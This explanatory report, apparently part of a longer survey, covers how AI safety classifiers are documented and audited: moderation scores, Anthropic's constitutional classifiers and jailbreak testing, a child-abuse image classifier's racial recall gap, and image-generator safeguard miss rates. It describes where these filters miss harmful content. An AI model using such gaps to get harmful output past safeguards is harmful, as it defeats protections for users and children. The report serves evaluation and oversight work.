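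Two classifiers trained on the same data by different methods can also rank differently depending on the benchmark. Piao and colleagues compared an existing image classifier, QwenGuard-7B, with one that they trained by reinforcement learning on the same data. QwenGuard scored higher on the benchmark that came with that data (84.6 to 71.8) but lower on UnsafeBench, a separate test of harmful images (43.6 to 62.4).

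### A classifier that reads the whole policy

Some recent classifiers have no fixed taxonomy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, labels content under a written policy that its user supplies. An outsider can know the complete policy such a classifier is given, so its accuracy gives some idea of how much the policy text alone determines the correct labels.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once. An answer counted as right only if the label was correct under every policy. The larger model was right on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller one on 43.6%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy with ten policies, or about 86% with five.

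On the same test, an internal OpenAI model built for this kind of work scored 52.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger classifier, scored 32.5%. These models all had the same policies and inputs, so the 20-point spread comes from differences between the models.

The results were better on a simpler task, the test set OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation paper, where both model sizes had an F1 of 82.9%. Berlin and Swanda also found that the smaller model benefits from a longer policy. It classified the content differently from Opus 4.6 in 29 of every 1,000 conversations when given a paragraph on harassment, and in two when given the full guide. This shows that the two models are consistent with each other, though both could be wrong.

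OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Either the examples contain information missing from the policy, or gpt-oss-safeguard cannot extract everything the policy contains. Either way, someone who has the policy but not the examples knows less about the resulting labels than the developer does.

SingGuard, the classifier whose operators can substitute their own rules, has a similar problem. Its developers warn that giving a model a new policy does not guarantee that the model will follow it. *SingGuard* reports a test in which the rules changed from case to case. A general-purpose model was right 64.7% of the time, and even SingGuard, trained specifically to follow changing rules, was right only 74.2% of the time.

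### Training data written from a constitution

The best reply to this argument is that some developers, such as Anthropic, generate their training examples from a constitution. If they publish it, outsiders can read the rules behind the examples and learn much more than they would from a list of categories.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic does this:

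1. The developers write rules describing both harmful and harmless content.
2. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes requests across all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The developers multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards.
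4. They add ordinary harmless material, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its users.
5. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score with each new word or part of a word, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.
6. They choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit was an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations.

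The paper publishes a complete constitution for a classifier on chemical weapons. The harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading controls on those in Schedules 1 and 2. The harmless part is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and forensic science. Few readers would guess from the category name "chemical weapons" that the harmless part also includes counterfeiting money and planning an assassination, which are there because this classifier is meant to ignore every harm except chemical weapons.

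HaloGuard's developers follow the same approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a constitution that lists both the behaviour to block and legitimate contexts to protect, such as journalism and support for victims. The developers finalised the constitution before generating any data.

Taxonomies usually leave out the harmless rules, which matter a great deal. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without examples generated from harmless rules, including those examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. The examples probably help because a classifier trained on them produces fewer false positives, so its developers can lower the threshold and catch more harmful requests without exceeding their limit on false positives.

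But the same experiments show that a constitution does not determine the classifier. Sharma and colleagues used the same data and settings to train classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the base model, one trained to be helpful and harmless, and one trained only to be helpful. The base model gave the best results. The researchers suspect that the other versions' earlier training conflicted with the constitution's definition of harm, for example by teaching them to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful. In another experiment, they varied only the size of the model, and larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive limit.

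The printed constitution would not have helped anyone predict the classifier's errors. Anthropic has explained that Claude should help with college chemistry homework, and the classifier flagged only 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge. It flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, which are also harmless but much harder. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's limited ability in advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors.

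Two versions of another system, which Anthropic built to block dangerous information about several kinds of weapons, differed even more. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, while an improved version with the same aim refused about 1.74%. The researchers had expanded the rules describing harmless content, reset the thresholds and added more varied training data, so no single change explains the improvement. Both versions would have fitted the same published list of harms.

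*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor system, gives a cleaner comparison of two systems that Anthropic trained by the same method, with a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. One system checked requests and answers separately, while the other read each answer together with the request that prompted it. The paper reports that invited testers found serious weaknesses in the second system about half as often per query, although that rate is based on only two weaknesses.

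Anthropic also keeps much of the process private. Sharma and colleagues say they "omit certain details to preserve system security". They published the rules but not the training examples, so outsiders cannot check how well the examples cover each rule or how often the model that wrote them misunderstood a rule. The thresholds depend partly on Anthropic's own collection of jailbreaks, so outsiders could not reproduce them, even though WildChat is public.

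Outsiders may also not know which constitution a classifier uses. The prototype that invited testers attacked used a different constitution from the one published in the paper, and the paper describes the prototype's constitution only in general terms. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating constitutions regularly as weaknesses emerge, so a published one can soon be out of date. An outsider could write new test requests from the 2025 rules, but a surprising answer from one of Anthropic's current products might only mean that the company had since changed the rules.

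## Model cards and system cards: the developer's own measurements

Taxonomies and constitutions don't include error rates, so anyone who wants them without running tests has to rely on the developer's measurements, which are mostly published in model cards and system cards. To use these figures, a reader needs to know what the developer measured, which examples it used, and whether anyone else could repeat the measurement.

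### Where the two kinds of document come from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. The proposal responded to errors that had been discovered only after release. Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper's main remedy was to report results separately for each group of people and for combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a bad result for a minority.

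One of the proposal's two example cards was for a toxic-comment classifier, so the format has covered content classifiers from the start. A card should state the intended uses, the performance measures, the decision thresholds, and the test data with the reasons for choosing them. Mitchell and colleagues asked for less on training data because they accepted that a developer might be able to give only the distribution of various factors in it. They also did not want cards to force companies to reveal proprietary techniques. A developer can therefore follow the proposal and keep its training data private.

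System cards are meant to cover a whole product, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for better system cards, argues that most concentrate on the main model and omit the security and safety controls around it. It also argues that companies use such different sections, metrics and risk taxonomies that their products are extremely difficult to compare.

### Thirteen scores for OpenAI's moderation classifier

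OpenAI's June 2026 document for its free moderation classifier gives one performance figure for each of the thirteen categories, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening 0.637 |
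| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Violent 0.725 |

A classifier that outputs scores has no single precision or recall. Each possible threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting all the pairs produces a curve. The area under the curve is 1 if every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one. A common way to calculate it is to rank the test items by score, note the precision at each harmful item and take the average. If there are *n* harmful items and the *i*-th of them stands at rank *k<sub>i</sub>*, then:

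$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i}{k_i}$$

Suppose a test set has four harmful posts and four harmless ones, and the classifier ranks the harmful posts first, second, fourth and seventh. The precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and their average is 0.83.

Now suppose the tester adds more harmless posts, so that there are ten like each of the original four. The same classifier gives similar posts similar scores, but the harmful posts now rank 1st, 2nd, 13th and 34th. The AUPRC falls to 0.59 because the base rate has fallen from 50% to 9%. A classifier that scored posts at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate. OpenAI's lowest figure, 0.637 for threatening harassment, would therefore be very good if 5% of the test items were threatening harassment, and close to worthless if 60% were.

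OpenAI does not give the base rates. All seven narrower categories score lower than the broad categories they belong to, and rarity alone could produce that pattern. Threatening harassment is a kind of harassment, so the test set must contain less of it than of harassment as a whole. The classifier may also be worse at recognising the narrower categories, perhaps because it had fewer examples to learn from. The scores in the table are not enough to separate these explanations, so they do not show that the classifier handles sexual content better than threats.

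The figures don't give recall at the default threshold either. In the first version of the eight-post example, a high threshold that flags only the top two posts has 50% recall and no false positives. A low one that flags the top seven has 100% recall, but it also flags three of the four harmless posts. The AUPRC is 0.83 in both cases. Most developers who use OpenAI's classifier probably rely on its flags, which depend on the thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every card include decision thresholds, but OpenAI's document omits them.

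AUPRC is more useful for comparing two classifiers on the same test set, because the base rate is then the same for both. OpenAI seems to make such a comparison when it reports on its attempt to reduce demographic bias. The company warns that its classifiers may be biased towards certain demographic attributes, because such bias is common in training data. To reduce it, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which were hateful when the subject was a real group and harmless when it was an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. If OpenAI used one test set for both measurements, the increase is good evidence that the examples helped. It doesn't measure how much bias remains, and OpenAI says only that the method reduced bias "to some degree".

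### How much of the moderation test outsiders can repeat

OpenAI says the test set contains only public samples, and links to the repository of its 2022 moderation paper. The classifier is free to use and its name includes a date, so a tester can request the same version, submit the samples and recalculate the scores.

A rerun would probably not cover the whole table. The 2022 taxonomy had no category for illicit advice, so unless OpenAI has since added labels to the public samples, nobody can use them to check the two figures for that category. OpenAI also names four other public data sets on which it compared its classifier with Perspective API, an older tool for scoring toxic comments, but the document doesn't give the results. OpenAI downsampled one of the four sets (used only part of the data), which can change the base rate, so a tester would need to know which comments it kept.

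Even a rerun that matched the published figures exactly would support only a narrow claim. The figures cover only text, although six of the categories also apply to images. OpenAI measured them in September 2024, about 20 months before it published the document, and notes that they do not cover newer data sets. OpenAI also trained the classifier partly on public data and describes no check for overlap with the test samples. If the classifier had seen some of those samples in training, a rerun would reproduce the inflated score. A match also would not show how the classifier performs in real use.

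### A model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to ROOST, which makes free software for online safety teams, it was the first model card for any CSAM classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

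A few months earlier, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, had tried to explain why no such card existed. Fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new abuse images, so their customers have little leverage. The test data are illegal to possess in most countries. And no company wants to publish imperfect results when its competitors publish nothing.

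They also described two very different ways to build such a classifier. One is to train it on confirmed abuse images. The other is to combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second doesn't require holding illegal images, but it can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity. Both kinds could have the same entry in a taxonomy, and François and colleagues report that safety engineers usually cannot find out which kind a supplier uses.

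According to OpenAI's model card, the company trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. It did so through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives reports of child sexual abuse images. The card also defines the classifier's categories and describes its architecture and intended uses.

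OpenAI describes additional "internal signals" for severe subcategories of abuse. Organisations that use the classifier presumably do not receive those signals, so it may score categories that its output does not show. An outsider could not have learned about the signals from the public output.

The most striking result is that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abuse image tagged as Black.

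An average would have hidden this weakness. If 5% of the abuse images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall recall would be 85.7%, only 1.3 points lower than without the weak group. The overall figure depends on the mix of images, just as it depended on the mix of overt and indirect requests in the earlier example.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless the group was very small. Even with only 100 independent images, the 95% margin of error around 61.3% would be about ten percentage points, much less than the gap between 61.3% and 84.5%. But abuse images often come in series showing the same child, and 100 images from a few cases would be much weaker evidence than 100 unrelated ones.

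The labels are also uncertain. The card uses estimated race, and Rodriguez and colleagues object that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. A classifier may respond to skin tone or lighting, which those categories capture poorly. They also say that their conclusion about real children depends on the test set being true to life.

There is other evidence that the problem is real. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that University of Bristol researchers found existing detection tools frequently do worse on victims from underrepresented backgrounds. OpenAI's figure is also easier to believe than a flattering one because the company had no commercial reason to invent such an embarrassing result, though it could still have mismeasured it.

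ROOST lists further limitations from the card, including that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. According to the card, precision on a held-out test set (examples kept out of training) can also differ greatly from precision in real traffic. This is expected because abuse images are far rarer in ordinary uploads than in a set built from past cases.

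### Praise and reservations from outside experts

Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card and thought OpenAI deserved credit for revealing the racial disparity. They also said people should expect the company to investigate the cause and show improvement. Because no other developer publishes such a card, they could not tell whether competing classifiers do better or worse on the same groups. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably have different weaknesses.

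These experts know the field well, but they are not entirely neutral. Camille François and Margaret Mitchell, who first proposed model cards, both contributed to the April article calling for child-safety model cards and the November article praising one. François is also the founding president of ROOST, whose review software OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch. Their criticism of the racial gap is more persuasive because they had campaigned for this kind of document and had a strong incentive to present it as a success.

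One objection to publishing such results is that abusers could learn which images are most likely to get through. François and colleagues reply that adversaries find weaknesses anyway, and that safety teams cannot compensate for weaknesses they don't know about. A team that knows its classifier does badly on some images can send more of those to human reviewers. The reply is fairly convincing for recall by group, which is useful to a safety team but gives an abuser little practical instruction. It would be less convincing for a precise account of how to alter an image to avoid detection.

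Very few outsiders could check the card's figures, even leaving aside the law on holding such images. An organisation needs OpenAI's approval to use the classifier. According to ROOST, approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, which most academic auditors would lack. An approved organisation could measure precision on its own traffic by calculating the share of flags its reviewers confirm. Measuring recall would be much harder, because someone would have to find the abuse images that the classifier missed.

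NCMEC's role in training and testing the classifier gives the figures slightly more support, because at least one organization outside OpenAI knows part of how they were produced. But helping to build a classifier is different from auditing it, and OpenAI itself calls for shared, independent testing of these systems.

### Half the flags and twice the precision

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives three results from this comparison:

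- the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images;
- it would find roughly the same number of abuse images;
- a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

A reader can check these against each other without seeing any images. Suppose the old tool flags *N* images, of which *T* show abuse. The new classifier flags 0.52*N* and still finds *T*. The ratio of the two precisions is:

$$\frac{T/(0.52\,N)}{T/N} = \frac{1}{0.52} \approx 1.92$$

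The three results are consistent, because a precision 1.92 times as high is "about twice" as high. For precision to double exactly, the new classifier would have to find 4% more abuse images than the old tool, which is still "roughly the same number".

The agreement between the three results is much weaker evidence that they are right than a disagreement would have been that at least one was wrong or badly worded, because the third follows from the first two by arithmetic. OpenAI presumably calculated all three from the same flags and labels, so if reviewers wrongly labelled some harmless images as abuse, the error would affect all three figures without making them disagree.

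The results also barely constrain the precision itself. A rise from 2% to about 4% would fit them, as would a rise from 40% to 77%. The old precision was at most about 52%, since the new precision cannot exceed 100% (or slightly more, if the new classifier finds slightly fewer abuse images). Anthropic's reported 85% cut in biology fallbacks is also a relative figure, so it doesn't show how common fallbacks were before or after the change.

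Finding the same number of abuse images does not establish either tool's recall, the share of all abuse images it finds. If each tool found 500, the comparison would look the same whether the uploads contained 510 or 1,000. The tools could also find different images, in which case running both would protect more children than replacing one with the other.

The practical gain could still be large. If the old tool's precision was 10%, then 1,000 flags contained 100 abuse images and 900 false alarms. The new classifier would produce 520 flags, 420 of them false alarms, so reviewers would have less than half as many false alarms to go through.

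Newsroom America summarises results reported by three companies that tested the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This figure measures precision for high-confidence flags only. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The ban rate doesn't measure precision, because a company may have grounds to ban someone for an image that is not abuse, or may decide against a ban for one that is. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a recall figure for one type of image.

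These results came from people outside OpenAI, which makes them somewhat more credible. But they use three different measures on three different collections of images, so a reader cannot combine them to estimate how the classifier would perform on another service.

### ChatGPT Images and the whole safety stack

OpenAI's system cards for its image generator report on a chain of safeguards (which the company calls the safety stack) together with the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the sequence:

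1. A language model checks the request and refuses it if it violates policy.
2. A second model, the "safety reasoning model", checks any text and images on their way into the image generator.
3. The generator produces an image.
4. The safety reasoning model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI wrote difficult prompts designed to produce forbidden images and recorded the outcome of each. The figures below are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the product's two models.

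| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The last column shows how often the product failed, which a parent or regulator may care about most. It does not show how good the classifiers are, because an unsafe image reaches the user only if the generator produces it and the checks then miss it. The product failed on under 1% of both sexual and hate prompts. The safeguards blocked almost nine in ten sexual prompts, whereas the generator itself turned nearly nine in ten hate prompts into something harmless, leaving much less for the safeguards to catch.

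A reader can roughly estimate the safeguards' recall by dividing the blocked share by the sum of the blocked and shown shares. This gives about 99% for sexual prompts and 78% for wrongdoing, a much wider difference than the last column suggests. But some blocked prompts would have produced harmless images, so these estimates are probably too high. If only half of the blocked wrongdoing prompts would have produced an unsafe image, recall for wrongdoing would be 64%.

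OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published five months earlier, reveals more. To test its safeguards, OpenAI let the generator produce an image for each prompt, then checked whether each layer of safeguards would have caught each unsafe image. OpenAI tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before generating an image.

| Measure | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
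|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Share that broke the policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Share of images that were safe or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Judged by the last row, the two modes are equally safe. The safeguards, however, missed 3.9% of the unsafe images in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode, more than three times as many. If *v* is the share of images that break the policy and *R* is the combined recall, the share of unsafe images that users would see is:

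$$u = v\,(1 - R)$$

This comes to about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Thinking mode generated far fewer forbidden images, which made up for the weaker performance of the safeguards. A reader who saw only the last row would miss this difference.

OpenAI says it trained the thinking mode to transform harmful requests into safe ones. The unsafe images that remain may be unusually subtle and so harder for a classifier to catch. If so, the classifier's recall would depend on which generator it is paired with, and even the separate figures for each layer would not measure the classifier alone.

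The figures also depend on another OpenAI model, an automated grader that decided which images were unsafe by consensus over ten judgements. If the grader and the image check miss the same unsafe images, those images count as safe and the measured recall is too high. Human labels on a random sample of the images would help show how often this happens, but the card doesn't report any.

Neither card gives a false-positive rate. A product that blocked every request would show no unsafe images, and its safeguards would have perfect recall. Its share of safe images in the first table would fall to zero, but that column covers only prompts designed to produce forbidden images, so it does not show how often the safeguards block ordinary requests. OpenAI used to publish more about this. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), on an earlier image generator, included a score for avoiding unnecessary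 refusals.

The September card also dropped the separate recall figures for the prompt and image checks. In both 2026 cards, OpenAI says it has moved from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" towards evaluating whether harmful images actually result. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but it is less useful for checking whether a classifier matches its taxonomy, because the product can still be safe when the classifier fails to recognise a category.

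### Small samples and changing tests

The September card does not give the number of prompts in each category, but readers can sometimes infer it from the percentages. All the extremism figures, including those for the other model and the older product, are multiples of 1/39 after rounding. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI used 39 extremism prompts. The 0.00% in the table would then mean no failures in 39 attempts, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

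OpenAI acknowledges some of this, warning that the automated labels may contain errors and that the prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. It also reports that none of the changes in the share of unsafe images shown were statistically significant, so chance could explain the drop in the overall share from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% for Sunburst.

Figures from different cards are harder still to compare. In April, undetected unsafe images from Images 2.0 in standard mode made up about 0.9% of all images. The September card gave 1.64% for Images 2.0, nearly twice as much. But OpenAI had reorganised the evaluation in between, and the new version also counts prompts that the safeguards block before any image exists, so the increase does not show that the product became less safe.

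Some claims in the cards have no figures. OpenAI tested how well the safety reasoning model detects images that could help someone make a biological weapon, using 772 images. It reported recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text safeguards but gave neither rate. It also described the 772 images as falling into the risk category. If all of them did, every image the classifier flagged would be a correct detection, and precision would be 100%. Either the set also contained harmless images or the precision result came from somewhere else.

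### How completely developers fill in their documents

The OpenAI documents are more informative than most. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 32,000 model cards, which found that the evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) examined ten cards along with 26 sets of ethical guidelines and earlier research. It found that developers wrote mainly about what their models could do and how reliable they were, and tended to overlook fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

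*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models. Its software searched for documents on each topic, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Safety-related topics carried the most weight. The leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%.

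Child safety evaluations were among the largest gaps. They were worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 116 of the 200 available points. The models lost 148 points for tests of deceptive behaviour, which were also worth four points per model. The researchers separately read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, whereas about 65% mentioned a safety evaluation, often superficially.

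These scores measure whether a developer has written about a topic, and a developer can earn as many points for a wrong figure as for a right one. Mamirov and colleagues' scheme also has no separate item for a safety classifier's thresholds or error rates. OpenAI's table of thirteen AUPRC scores would probably count as detailed coverage under it, although the table includes no threshold or base rate.

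## Testing a deployed classifier by sending it queries

Outsiders have query access if they can send a classifier inputs and see its outputs, without seeing its weights or data. They can then measure recall and false-positive rates on items they choose, rather than rely on the developer's measurements. The choice of items strongly affects the results.

### From a published category to test items

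Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a moderation service detects hate speech. A careful audit would go roughly like this:

1. The auditor turns the published category into a rule precise enough to label with, and lists the kinds of content to cover. For hate speech these might be open abuse, hostile stereotypes without slurs, and harmless text about the same groups.
2. The auditor writes or collects items of each kind.
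3. At least two people label every item under the rule, without seeing the classifier's answers.
4. The auditor decides which output will count as a detection.
5. The auditor sends the items and records the date, the version of the classifier and every score.
6. The auditor compares the answers with the labels, separately for each kind of content.

How testers handle disputed items can change the results a good deal. Dropping every item the labellers disagree on gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier, because people disagree most about hard cases.

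The results of a hate speech test can also depend on which of the classifier's outputs the tester counts. If the tester counts only the hate flag, a hateful post that the service labels "insult" is scored as a miss. If the tester counts any flag, an ordinary insult that the service correctly labels "insult" is scored as a false positive.

### How many items a claim needs

Suppose a classifier flags all 300 harmful items in a test. Its true miss rate, *m*, could still be above zero. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching 300 independent items in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* items without a miss, the bound is:

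$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. A few misses loosen the bound considerably.

| Misses found | Upper bound from 300 items | Upper bound from 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Each bound applies only to the kind of item sampled. If the classifier catches all 300 overt requests in a sample, that gives no bound on how many disguised ones it misses. The items must also be independent, because 300 rewordings of one request are closer to a single test than to 300.

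An auditor who wants to bound the miss rate at 1% for each of OpenAI's thirteen moderation categories needs 3,900 harmful items. Each of those bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor needs about 7,200 items for 95% confidence in all thirteen together. The same arithmetic applies to false positives, where even 6,000 harmless requests without a false flag would only just support a bound of 0.05%.

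Queries can be cheap. Microsoft charged $0.40 per thousand calls for its moderation service in 2024, so 3,000 calls would have cost $1.20. Finding and labelling 3,000 independent harmful items takes far more work than sending them.

A large sample can still mislead if it does not resemble the content the classifier receives in use. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 honest auditors who each held part of a public set of comments. Each auditor measured the difference, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the rates at which a language model flagged comments about two groups. When the auditors held similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When they held very different ones, the span was 1.81, and many auditors got the direction of the difference wrong. An auditor working alone could not have detected a problem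 from its own data.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that auditors pool their counts without sharing their test items. In their simulation of simple pooling, two dishonest auditors among 22 could make an unfair model look fair by reporting invented counts. The proposed method therefore gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent from one round to the next.

### Five services and five million queries

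Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation classifier, and Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They sent over five million English-language queries between March and August 2024.

They used four public datasets that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless:

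- Civil Comments (50,000 items), which contains fairly long reader comments from news sites;
- HateXplain (14,000), which contains short and mostly explicit posts;
- the Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC (33,000), which concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults;
- ToxiGen (7,800), which is partly machine-written and expresses hatred indirectly.

Hartmann and colleagues kept only items that at least three annotators had agreed on, so the services probably do worse on text in general than they did in this study.

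The first of three experiments compared the services' answers with the labels. Each cell below gives the share of hateful items that the service missed, then the share of harmless items that it flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
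| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 56% / 3% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

OpenAI's ToxiGen figures in this table are corrected from *Lost in Moderation*, which prints a miss rate of 33.2% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. On a test set that is half hateful, those rates would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. An earlier audit by three of the same researchers, *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), gives the same accuracy but a miss rate of 56.0%. Its false-positive rate of 33.2% was probably meant to be 3.3%, because rates of 56.0% and 3.3% reproduce both the accuracy and the F1 score in *Lost in Moderation*. At a miss rate of 33.2%, OpenAI's classifier would be the best of the five at catching indirect hatred, but at 56.0% it ranks behind Google's and Amazon's.

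Every service missed a larger share of the hateful items in the two datasets of implicit hate than in the two explicit ones. Google's missed the fewest, but mainly because it flagged so many items, hateful or not. The 2024 audit, which covered four of the five services, also found that all four detected implicit hate poorly.

Some of these misses come from the threshold rather than from a failure to separate hateful items from harmless ones. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's classifier ranked hateful items above harmless ones fairly reliably, with an AUROC of 0.87. Perspective's AUROC was 0.83, although it missed three-quarters of the hateful items. Both scored many hateful items above harmless ones but still below the threshold. A site that used either service could have caught more hateful items by lowering the threshold, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would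 have helped much less with Microsoft's service, whose AUROC was 0.67.

### Errors by group

Hartmann and colleagues also compared results for eight groups of people. For each group they built a test set with half its items about that group and half drawn at random from the whole dataset, and calculated the AUROC. These are the results on ToxiGen, where 50% is what guessing would achieve:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
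|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Asian people | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Latinx people | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Muslims | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |
| Disabled people | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |

OpenAI's classifier performed most evenly across groups. Microsoft's did no better than guessing on text about LGBTQIA+ people. But which groups a classifier handles best or worst depends on the dataset. On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all had their lowest scores for LGBTQIA+ people, while on HateXplain, Amazon and OpenAI had their highest scores for them. A general claim that a service is worst at protecting one group therefore needs evidence from more than one dataset.

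Some of the groups also have few test items. ToxiGen has only 202 items about women, half of them hateful, so a miss rate near 50% for that group would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people. Since 200 of the items were harmless, it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues call this severe over-moderation and urge Google to recalibrate the service.

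Another possible explanation is that Hartmann and colleagues may have included topic categories when they tested Google's service, which scores text for topics such as religion, health, finance and weapons as well as for harms. They chose the categories that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them. If they did include religion and health, almost any text about Jewish people, Muslims or disabled people would have counted as flagged. Google's service performed worst for these groups on every dataset with figures for them. The words that contributed most to its false positives also fit this explanation. They include "weapon", "drunk", "Mormon", "Hindu" and "tax".

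The researchers say the result held with other combinations of categories, though in 2024 they added that they could not entirely rule out an error of their own. A rerun that counted only Google's categories for toxic, insulting and derogatory text would help settle the question.

### Identity words, implicit hate and counter-speech

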